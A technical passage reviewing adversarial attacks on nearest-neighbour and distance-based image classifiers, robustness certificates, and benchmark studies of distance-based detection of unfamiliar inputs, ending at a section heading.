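Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A vote among neighbours has no useful gradient. Suppose a photograph's embedding is 0.2 from the nearest 60 sign and 0.5 from the nearest 50 sign. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule labels the photograph "60", and would still do so if the distances were 0.3 and 0.4. The label changes only when the 50 sign is closer, so until then an attacker can't tell from the label which changes bring the photograph nearer to an error.

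Exhaustive search is rarely practical because each set of k stored examples can have its own region of the space in which those examples are the nearest. With 2,000 stored examples and k = 5, there are about 270 trillion such sets. Standard attacks therefore failed or gave poor results on neighbour-based systems, and these results were easy to mistake for robustness.

The encoder's output and the distances do change smoothly, so an attacker can replace the vote with a differentiable stand-in, such as a smooth function of the distances to a few stored examples. The attacker then checks the altered image on the real system. The stand-in can be inaccurate as long as its gradient usually points in a useful direction. The vote's lack of a gradient made the boundary between labels harder to find, but did not move it farther from the image.

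### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors under direct attack

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, used such a stand-in to attack Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their attack was white-box, and any wrong label counted as a success. It reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 0.00% with an average L2 change of 2.164, or about 0.08 per pixel if spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels. The system had looked safer under a weaker attack from Papernot and McDaniel's original paper, which left 16.02% accuracy and needed a larger average change of 3.459.

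Another attack targeted a plain nearest-neighbour rule that compared pixels. It reduced accuracy from 95.74% to 9.89%, but the average change was 6.565, and most changes were visible or made the digit resemble another one. Some of the changes that fooled Deep k-Nearest Neighbors were imperceptible.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack and measured how small a change it needed. It succeeded on all 100 digits that they tried for each neighbour-based system, so the systems differ only in the average size of the change:

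| System | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| Neighbours at one layer | 99.1% | 1.52 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Neighbours among raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 2.19 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on an adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.46 |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 96.5% | 2.83 |

Searching for neighbours at every layer raised the required change by about 26% over the ordinary network. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered examples with their correct labels, doubled it. Adding a neighbour search to the adversarially trained network improved accuracy but reduced the required change from 2.83 to 2.46. Small differences may not be meaningful, because Sitawarin and Wagner used a different attack on the two networks without a neighbour search than on those with one.

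Comparing raw pixels was more robust than comparing embeddings from a normally trained network, because there is no encoder to magnify a small change. But the traffic-sign trials showed that raw pixels are a poor basis for classifying street photographs, so a designer can't simply remove the encoder.

### Attacks on metric-learning models

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses networks trained only to classify. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested encoders trained directly on distances, with the contrastive or the triplet loss. The encoders produced 128-dimensional unit vectors, and each input took the label of its single nearest neighbour. For the bird, car and product photographs, the test classes did not appear in training. The white-box attacks took five steps.

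The table gives accuracy for encoders trained with the contrastive loss. The encoders in the last two columns were also adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations.

| Images | Unaltered | L2 change up to 4 | L∞ change up to 0.01 | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, L∞ change up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59.1% | 8.6% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
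| Products | 71.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Website screenshots | 78.2% | 45.5% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

The triplet loss gave no better protection, so training an encoder to separate classes by distance evidently doesn't make those distances stable. Under the L∞ attack, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 4.0% on birds and from 69.6% to 0.2% on products.

The accuracy figures under attack are probably too high, especially for L2. Each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changing every value by the L∞ limit of 0.01 gives an L2 change of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. If both limits use the same pixel scale, the L2 limit of 4 therefore allows every change that the L∞ limit allows, and others. But the L2 attack did less damage on all four collections, so it must have missed stronger changes within its limit.

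Adversarial training is harder with pair and triplet losses because the loss for one image depends on the others it is grouped with. Panum and colleagues altered only the positive example and trained the encoder to keep it close to the anchor anyway. They avoided altering negatives because very small distances to negatives can make training unstable. On products, the method raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 53.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five points. On birds, the trained encoder still lost about two thirds of its correct answers under attack.

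The screenshots come from a system that recognises phishing pages by their resemblance to genuine websites. People who make phishing pages have a motive to attack it, and they control much of what their pages look like. VisualPhishNet, an earlier detector whose designers had tried to make it robust, fell from 64.0% to 42.8% under the L∞ attack, compared with 56.7% for the new training method.

### Inspecting factory parts with a public encoder

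Many recent systems take a large general-purpose encoder, leave its weights unchanged (frozen), and add a reference set. *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) reports attacks on AnomalyDINO, a system of this kind that looks for defects in manufactured parts. AnomalyDINO uses DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and needs only a few photographs of good parts.

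AnomalyDINO scores a part as follows:

1. It divides each reference photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes an embedding for every patch. A square photograph with sides of 448 pixels has 1,024 patches, each with an embedding of 384 numbers in the smallest version of DINOv2.
2. It stores these embeddings in a memory bank, the reference set.
3. It divides a new photograph in the same way and gives each patch a score, the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to any stored patch.
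4. It averages the highest 1% of the patch scores, about ten patches, to get the image's score.

A scratch should produce a few patches unlike any in the bank, and therefore a high image score. This design relies on the novelty-as-distance assumption and also on stability, because a few patches determine the result.

Khan and Krawczyk first posted the work in October 2025 with a simple attack, which took one step with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and used a linear classifier on the patch embeddings as a stand-in. With four reference images, AUROC fell from 97.6% to 59.7% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of 15 kinds of objects and textures, and from 91.2% to 52.2% on VisA, a harder collection of 12 kinds of objects. Adding reference images hardly helped. With 16, AUROC on MVTec-AD fell from 98.3% to 61.1%.

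In a later version, they replaced the linear classifier with a small network, called DistanceProbe, and used a 20-step attack with the same limit. They also tested a defence and added MPDD, a collection of metal parts. The table gives image-level AUROC with four reference images:

| Collection | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
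| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to score good parts higher than defective ones. On MVTec-AD, a defective part scored higher than a good one only about a quarter of the time. The one-step attack had left the detector slightly better than guessing, which again shows how much a robustness figure can depend on the attack.

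An attack that reverses a ranking has to push the scores of good and defective parts in opposite directions. A saboteur in a factory would probably want only to let defects through or only to halt production with false alarms. The attacker would also have to alter the digital image after the camera records it. The experiment therefore measures how unstable the distances are, and the likelihood of a real attack depends on who can access the image data.

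The defence changes both the image and its patch embeddings. PatchShift moves the photograph by a random number of pixels each time the system runs, so that the patches no longer line up with those the attacker planned for. Khan and Krawczyk also trained a small network, FeaturePurifier, to restore each disturbed patch embedding to its clean value. They trained it on the few reference photographs, using attacked copies and copies with random noise.

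The defence's reported gain in image-level AUROC is about 27% over the attacked baseline, which matches only the smallest gain in the results, 27.3 percentage points on MPDD. The gains were 36.9 points on VisA and 50.4 on MVTec-AD. The defence also seems to reduce performance very little when there is no attack. With one reference image, the defended detector scored 96.4% on unaltered MVTec-AD images, against 96.5% for the undefended detector in the first version.

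These gains start from a reversed ranking, so much of the improvement only brings the detector back to the level of guessing. On VisA, the defended score of 61.8% is 12 points above guessing and 29 points below the score without an attack. Results also varied widely between products. With one reference image, the defended detector had an AUROC under attack of 99.7% on leather and 96.3% on carpet, but only 32.9% on hazelnuts and 27.0% on screws. The ranking was still reversed for five of the 15 categories.

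The adaptive attack takes the defence into account, so it is the most important test of a published defence. It reduced AUROC by a further 9.1 points on MVTec-AD and 4.0 on MPDD. On VisA, the defended detector scored 0.7 points higher under the adaptive attack than under the original one. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original attack, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack wasn't the strongest possible, though the difference could also be chance.

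The defended detector did much better against an L2 attack, with 93.6% on MVTec-AD, 84.3% on VisA and 73.3% on MPDD, but this attack was far smaller. Its L2 limit for the whole image was 64/255, or about 0.25. Changing every value in a 448 × 448 pixel image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 24, which is 97 times that limit.

### A certificate for the nearest-neighbour rule

An attack experiment can only reveal weaknesses, whereas a certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses. For the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, the certificate follows from the encoder's Lipschitz bound, L, and the input's distances to two stored examples.

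Let s be the distance from a photograph's embedding to the nearest stored example with the label that the rule returns, and r the distance to the nearest example with any other label. The difference m = r − s is the margin. If the photograph changes by an amount δ in L2 length, its embedding moves by at most Lδ. By the triangle inequality, the example at distance s is then at most s + Lδ away, and every rival is at least r − Lδ away. The label stays the same as long as

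s + Lδ < r − Lδ, or equivalently δ < m/(2L)

The factor of 2 is there because the embedding may move away from one example and towards the other at the same time.

In the earlier example, a photograph was 0.2 from a 60 sign and 0.5 from a 50 sign, so m = 0.3. If L = 1, no change smaller than 0.3/2 = 0.15 can alter the label. If L = 50, the limit is 0.3/100 = 0.003. The smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit photograph is one brightness level in one colour value of one pixel, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certificate for L = 50 doesn't cover any change to such a photograph.

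Even for L = 1, the certified radius of 0.15 is small compared with the attacks. The traffic-sign photographs have 27,648 values each, so a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of about 5.2, or 35 times the certified radius. The certificate would cover changing about 1,460 of the values by one brightness level each.

Shrinking the whole embedding doesn't help, because it reduces m and L by the same factor. The certificate also can't exceed p/2 for any encoder, where p is the pixel distance between the new photograph and the closest one of another class. The embeddings of these two photographs are at most Lp apart, so m is at most Lp. For a 50 sign and a 60 sign in the same light, p can be small, so the certificate can be small however good the encoder is.

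A sharper calculation can enlarge the certificate without changing the encoder. Suppose the embedding is at distance s from a, the nearest example with the returned label, and at distance r from a rival b. It must move at least (r² − s²)/(2‖a − b‖) to become equally close to both. With s = 0.2, r = 0.5 and a and b 0.5 apart, this is 0.21 instead of 0.15. The certificate is the smallest such value over all rivals, which doesn't always come from the nearest one.

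A similar argument applies to alarms. If an input change of size δ moves the embedding by at most Lδ, the distance to the nearest stored example also changes by at most Lδ. When that distance is 0.3 above the alarm threshold and L = 1, no input change smaller than 0.3 can silence the alarm. The argument relies on the triangle inequality, which Euclidean distance obeys but 1 minus the cosine does not. For example, if three vectors in a plane point at 0°, 60° and 120°, the second is 0.5 from each of the others by the cosine measure, but the first and third are 1.5 apart. A designer who uses cosine similarity can scale the vectors to length one and compute the certificate from Euclidean distances.

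A certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has tampered with the reference set.

When a system compares raw pixels, there is no encoder and L is 1, so researchers can calculate exactly the smallest change that alters the label. Sitawarin and Wagner did this with a method by Yang and colleagues on images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 stored examples of each. The smallest change averaged 2.475 in L2 length. Their gradient attack found changes averaging 2.748, which overstated the classifier's robustness by about 11%.

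The exact method took about 30 hours for 100 digits, while the gradient attack took five minutes. It becomes impractical when k is greater than 1. It also doesn't work through a neural network, because constraints that are linear in the embedding are not linear in the image. The strongest guarantee in these experiments therefore applies to a small problem without a learned embedding. Khan and Krawczyk listed certified bounds for AnomalyDINO as future work.

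### Ordinary edits and a more resistant encoder

A Lipschitz bound describes the worst possible change, and most changes to a photograph are less harmful. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine ordinary edits, including JPEG compression, blur, fog and changes in brightness, move the embeddings of DINOv2 and CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned images. For each photograph, they applied an edit at several strengths and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. The embeddings have length 1, so the radius can't exceed 1.

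Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was more stable under every edit. For versions with the same architecture and similar size, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

The certificate guarantees that a photograph with a margin of 0.3 keeps its label if its embedding moves by less than 0.15. Two points in a ball are at most twice its radius apart, so at the average radius for JPEG compression, a DINOv2 embedding moves by less than 0.08 and the label would not change. At the average radius for defocus blur, the embedding could move by up to 0.29, which might change the label.

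The paper calls the encoders generally non-robust, but the edits it tested reduced accuracy much less than the attacks did. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the most harmful edit reduced a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0% and a DINOv2 classifier's from 86.6% to 82.2%. On photographs of food, frost reduced CLIP's accuracy from 92.0% to 79.3% and DINOv2's from 94.1% to 85.0%. These systems compared images with text or used a linear classifier, so a neighbour search might lose more or less. Visible blur and frost left most answers correct, whereas far smaller changes chosen by an attacker left almost none correct in the metric-learning tests. Testing a system in bad weather therefore gives little information about its resistance to attack.

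Encoder size also had opposite effects in the two kinds of test. The largest version of DINOv2 was more stable under ordinary edits than the next largest. Under attack, Khan and Krawczyk's defended detector scored 76.2% with the smallest version and 68.0% and 69.8% with two larger ones. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that the extra layers amplify small changes. The studies compared different versions of DINOv2, but an engineer can't assume that a bigger encoder is safer under both ordinary edits and attack.

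Evidence that DINOv2 resists attacks better than other encoders comes from research on detecting AI-generated pictures. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors built on three frozen encoders, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The attacker knew the whole detector in the white-box test, but in the other test knew only the encoder and trained a stand-in for the rest.

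| Encoder | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, white-box attack | Correct answers overturned, white-box | Correct answers overturned, encoder known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Swin | 0.79 | 0.00 | 100% | 99% |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 62% | 56% |

DINOv2 was clearly harder to attack than the other two. Musso and colleagues attribute this to its training on both whole images and patches, which probably leaves fewer sharp gradients for an attack to follow. They did not test that explanation directly. If it is correct, DINOv2 may resist attacks partly because harmful changes exist but are hard to find using gradients. Neighbour search once seemed resistant for the same reason.

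The result also conflicts less with Khan and Krawczyk's than the overturned answers suggest. An AUROC of 0.32 means the ranking was reversed, and it is not far from the 25.8% and 24.9% that AnomalyDINO reached at the same limit. The forensic detectors used a small classification network instead of a neighbour search, so both ways of using DINOv2 embeddings were vulnerable.

Keeping part of the system secret gave little protection in the forensic tests. Anyone can download DINOv2, so an attacker may know a factory's encoder without having seen its reference photographs. Musso and colleagues built attacks using a stand-in model, and these did nearly as well as the white-box attack when the stand-in was trained on the same images as the detector. They report high success rates with different training images too. A simpler attack, which only pushed the embedding away from its original position,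 was less effective than pushing it towards the wrong class. It overturned 50% of correct answers for CLIP and 28% for DINOv2.

### Spotting an attack from the distances

If attacks can't be prevented, the embedding might still help detect them. An altered image often ends up between classes or far from its usual neighbours, and a system could send such images to a person. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors computes a credibility score for this purpose, which is low when the neighbours' labels don't match the predicted label. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this score in 2019 and found it promising but not very effective, because some altered digits had high credibility and some ordinary digits had low credibility.

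Sitawarin and Wagner's later attack gave a more favourable result. By default, it makes the smallest change that alters the label, and the altered digits have very low credibility. When they required about 98% of the neighbours to support the wrong label, which gives a credibility of at least 0.275, the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39. It rose to 4.03 when they required all the neighbours to support the wrong label. Changes of this size were plainly visible and made the digit look partly like the wrong one. They caution that a better attack might need smaller changes.

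A filter that rejected every digit with a credibility below 0.275 could also reject up to about 27% of ordinary digits. A lower threshold would reject fewer ordinary digits but let through attacks with smaller changes.

In the first version of their work, Khan and Krawczyk proposed a different warning sign, entropy. They fitted a logistic curve that converts AnomalyDINO's score into a probability that the part is defective, then computed the entropy of that probability. Entropy is zero when the probability is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.693 when it is one half. With four reference images, the one-step attack raised average entropy from 0.099 to 0.506 on MVTec-AD and from 0.323 to 0.645 on VisA.

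Average entropy doesn't show how many attacked images an alarm would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Fitting the curve also required labelled images of defective parts, which a factory with only a few photographs of good parts may not have.

A stronger attack could also make this signal disappear. Entropy is high for scores near the middle of the curve, where many probably ended up after the one-step attack, since it left AUROC close to 50%. An attack that pushes a defective part's score well into the normal range gives it a probability near 0 and a low entropy. The 20-step attack reversed the ranking, so it may have moved many scores past the middle. An entropy-based alarm would then miss some of the most successful attacks.

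## Benchmark tests of distance as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Most unfamiliar inputs reach a system by accident, as when a car's camera photographs a foreign road sign or a new product turns up on a factory line. To test whether distance can detect such inputs, researchers take an encoder trained on one collection of photographs, add photographs from other collections, and count how many of the added ones the detector accepts as familiar. Scores on these benchmarks have improved considerably since 2022. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is mistaken, because training only on familiar classes does not require an encoder to keep the features that distinguish unfamiliar ones.

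### Two scores and a threshold

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, summarises the training embeddings by the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for the variation around those means. For a new embedding z, the score is

M(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is the squared distance to the nearest class mean. Suppose a class mean is (0, 0), and embeddings vary around it with variance 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. The embedding (2, 0) then scores 2²/4 = 1, while (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although both are 2 from the mean by Euclidean distance.

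The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues is

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where every embedding has length one and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training embedding. It doesn't assume that classes have any particular shape, but it needs the training embeddings themselves. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so with 2,048 numbers per embedding the reference set holds over two billion numbers. The class means and covariance matrix together hold about six million. In practice a sample is enough. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training embeddings and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

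For either score, engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar photographs pass. With 1,000 familiar photographs, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. This procedure needs no unfamiliar photographs, so it controls the rate of false alarms but not FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted.

### Near and far shifts

A semantic shift introduces classes that the encoder was not trained on. A covariate shift keeps the classes but changes how they look, as when cartoons replace photographs or medical images come from another hospital's scanner. Researchers call a semantic shift near if the new classes resemble the old ones and far if they don't. For a road-sign encoder, a foreign speed-limit sign is a near shift and a photograph of a cat is a far one.

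Near shifts are usually much harder to detect. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) present a variant of the Mahalanobis score, also called Mahalanobis++. They report the following FPR@95 values for SwinV2-B, an image encoder that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly.

| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 82.3% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
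| NINCO (hand-checked new classes) | 57.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Textures | 35.4% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O (varied web photographs) | 18.5% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Average | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |

Even the best of these detectors accepts about six in ten of the SSB-hard images, but it accepts fewer than one in 50 from iNaturalist. An average over the five collections therefore does little to predict how the detector would perform on a sixth.

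Whether a test collection counts as near also depends on the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sorted test collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the embeddings of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. A collection of house-number images was mid for encoders trained on CIFAR but far for encoders trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

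### Early results for nearest neighbours

Nearest neighbours did clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance when Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on the same networks in 2022. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and ordinary classification training, FPR@95 averaged 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Training with a contrastive loss reduced these figures to 11.1% and 16.5%. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the figures were 54.7% and 87.4% with ordinary training and 38.5% and 63.2% with contrastive training. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the large number of classes, which makes it less plausible that every class is a Gaussian cloud.

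This success depended on scaling every embedding to length one. Without that step, the nearest-neighbour detector would have accepted about 99% of the unfamiliar images, by their figures. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Many familiar images were therefore farther from their neighbours than unfamiliar images were.

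Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models three years later and found a different order. Averaged over all models and the five collections in the table above, FPR@95 was 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score. The way a network was trained could decide which was better. For one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Müller and Hein tested four versions that had all been through the larger ImageNet-21k collection but followed different training recipes:

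| Training recipe | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| orig | 38.6% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| miil | 45.0% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| augreg2 | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |

Nearest neighbours performed better for two recipes and worse for the other two. Sun and colleagues had also tested a ViT-B/16, and nearest neighbours performed better on all four of their test collections. Both results can be correct, but neither shows which score an engineer should use with a different network.

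### Removing the length of the embedding

Mahalanobis++ differs from the ordinary Mahalanobis score in one step. It divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. This reduced average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and improved 41 of the 44 models. It also beat nearest neighbours on all 44. (Müller and Hein say it did so in every case they considered, but on CIFAR-100 nearest neighbours won for one network, by less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

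Length matters because the ordinary score tends to be small for short embeddings. Suppose a class mean is (2, 0) and Σ is the identity matrix. An unfamiliar image at (0.3, 0.4) scores 1.7² + 0.4² = 3.05. Another at (3, 4) points in the same direction but scores 1² + 4² = 17. After scaling to length 1, the class mean is close to (1, 0), both images are at (0.6, 0.8), and both score 0.8 under the same matrix. Müller and Hein found that stretching the embeddings of unfamiliar images made those images easier to detect, while shrinking the embeddings made them harder to detect.

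Plain black or single-colour pictures often produce weak activations throughout the network, and hence short embeddings. This explains why the Mahalanobis score accepted pictures that clearly belong to no familiar class. In a test on 17 kinds of artificial image, the ordinary score accepted at least 10% of the images in 5, 10 and 14 of the kinds, respectively, for the three encoders that Müller and Hein highlight. Mahalanobis++ accepted less than 10% of the images in every kind for all three encoders.

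Scaling also made distances more comparable across classes. If embeddings followed Gaussian distributions with one shared covariance matrix, those in a class would have nearly equal lengths in high dimensions. For SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. At the 95% threshold, the ordinary score raised false alarms on photographs from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ on photographs from 728. If each of the roughly 50 test photographs per class had the same 5% chance of rejection, the number would be above 900, so some classes still produce more than their share of false alarms after scaling.

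Scaling doesn't fully explain the earlier results. According to Müller and Hein, the contrastive version of the Mahalanobis method that Sun and colleagues beat on ImageNet already used scaled embeddings. And two of the three models that scaling didn't help were transformers trained with the augreg recipe, whose embeddings already had regular lengths.

### Different winners for different networks

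Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier made a broader comparison in November 2025. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, with three methods on four collections of small photographs, and fine-tuned a vision transformer on the same collections. They compared 22 scores, including Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ and NNGuide, which adjusts a confidence score by nearest-neighbour similarity. Plain nearest-neighbour distance was not among them. They used a statistical test to find the group of scores that could not be told apart from the best.

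On VGG-13, the detection scores that most often ranked among the best for near shifts were computed from the network's class scores and used no distances. For larger shifts, the leading scores compared an embedding with class prototypes or with the boundaries between classes. On the fine-tuned transformer, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data.

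Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the leading group for either. On ImageNet models, however, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. The two 2025 studies therefore agree about ImageNet, but Müller and Hein's recommendation may not hold for smaller networks trained on small images. The studies also measured success differently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly averaged the risk among accepted inputs over all thresholds, though the best score by that measure was also in the leading group under FPR@95 in 83% of cases.

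Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detection scores would work best for a network from the network alone, which would help an engineer who can't test every score on every shift. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly the training classes cluster and how evenly they spread out. They fitted it to VGG-13 networks, then used it to choose a shortlist of about eight scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, and reduced the average shortfall by 55% for near shifts and 80% for far ones. Part of the gain comes from taking the best of about eight scores, although random shortlists of the same length did worse. On 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist did about as well as the predictor, so the method has worked only between similar convolutional networks.

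### The wrong question

Li and colleagues think that better scores can't solve the basic problem. A distance-based detector measures how far an input's embedding is from the training embeddings, but the engineer wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The detector misses any unfamiliar input that gets the same embedding as a familiar one, like the foreign sign in the triplet example.

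In their simplest case, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks in small photographs from CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then tested it on photographs of dogs. The training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. In a plot of the two main directions of the embedding, the dogs almost entirely covered the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

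To find out how common the problem is in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using embeddings from the same encoder. They then measured its AUROC on images it had not seen. They reasoned that an ordinary detector could hardly do better, because it is not trained on unfamiliar examples. They attribute the oracle's remaining errors to embeddings that are indistinguishable. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.90, they count the remaining 0.10 as irreducible error, which no detector using those embeddings could remove.

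They applied this to four networks trained on ImageNet, two convolutional and two transformers, with iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### Directions that help with one shift only

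The Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues traced much of this gap to directions of the embedding that carry no useful information about the shift. They ran a principal component analysis on the familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together, then recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, and nearly all of the gap to the oracle closed for the two transformers. Some of the gain may come from using the test results to choose the number of directions, but that effect should be small with only four options.

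Distance becomes a worse detector when the embedding has extra directions that don't help separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Suppose familiar embeddings have independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and unfamiliar ones differ only by a shift of 3 in a single coordinate. Using that coordinate alone, squared distance from the familiar mean separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.97. Adding 31 uninformative coordinates lowers the AUROC to about 0.76, and adding 383 lowers it to about 0.59. The shift still adds 9 to the average squared distance, but each added coordinate increases the random variation in that distance, so the two groups overlap more.

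Which directions are uninformative depends on the shift, so it is hard to choose which ones to drop. With a small vision transformer, Li and colleagues selected the best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD. This improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, two published scores that try to discount unhelpful directions using only familiar data, gave the transformers little or no benefit on ImageNet-OOD.

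Li and colleagues make the same point about density, the usual theoretical justification for distance, with a one-dimensional example in their appendix. Familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Distance from 0 ranks inputs by how improbable they are under the familiar distribution, and its AUROC is 0.86. Treating larger values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92, but this method relies on knowing where the unfamiliar values lie. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while distance would still score 0.86. Distance is therefore a reasonable choice when the direction of the shift is unknown, though Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

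They also found that describing familiar data more accurately can make detection worse. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix Σ of a ResNet-50's ImageNet embeddings with the identity matrix, which fits those embeddings less well, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. This seems to conflict with Müller and Hein's explanation that Mahalanobis++ works because scaled embeddings fit the Gaussian model better. The two experiments changed different things, so both findings can be true, but a good fit evidently doesn't guarantee good detection.

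### Whether the oracle marks a floor

Li and colleagues first call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance and then treat its remaining error as irreducible. The second claim is too strong, because the oracle is linear and the detectors are not. Suppose half the familiar embeddings lie at −1 on a line and half at 1, with all the unfamiliar ones at 0. A linear score rises or falls steadily along the line, so its AUROC is at most 0.5. Li and colleagues would then treat the remaining error of 0.5 as irreducible, even though the distance to the nearest familiar embedding separates the two groups perfectly.

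This weakness matters less in high dimensions, where a linear classifier can fit more points exactly. With 2,048 coordinates, as in a ResNet-50, a linear function can normally take the value 1 at all 1,000 class means and 0 at up to about 1,000 other points. A ResNet-18 has 512 coordinates and the small transformer has 384, so a linear function generally can't fit all their class means exactly and may miss unfamiliar embeddings that lie between classes. Training a nonlinear classifier on the same embeddings would show how much of the supposed error floor exists only because the oracle is linear, since any error it removed could not be irreducible.

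The oracle also uses only the last layer before the class scores. Lee and colleagues took embeddings from several layers, including early ones, but later researchers mostly dropped this practice. An early layer might still distinguish a dog from a cat when the last layer no longer does, so a floor for the last layer would not apply to a detector that uses other layers.

The dog example doesn't depend on a linear oracle, but it has other limits. The plot shows only two of many directions, and the AUROC of 0.537 is for the Mahalanobis score alone. Li and colleagues don't report how well a classifier trained on both dogs and cats would separate them in that embedding. The result shows that a standard detector can fail almost completely on an ordinary animal, which is serious enough to matter in a safety argument, but it doesn't show that every detector would fail.

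In a further test on ImageNet-OOD, the oracle had a higher AUROC than the best of six detectors for all 12 models. The oracle's error is therefore a useful estimate of the lowest error any detector could reach with a given encoder, but the true minimum could be lower.

### Encoders trained on broader data

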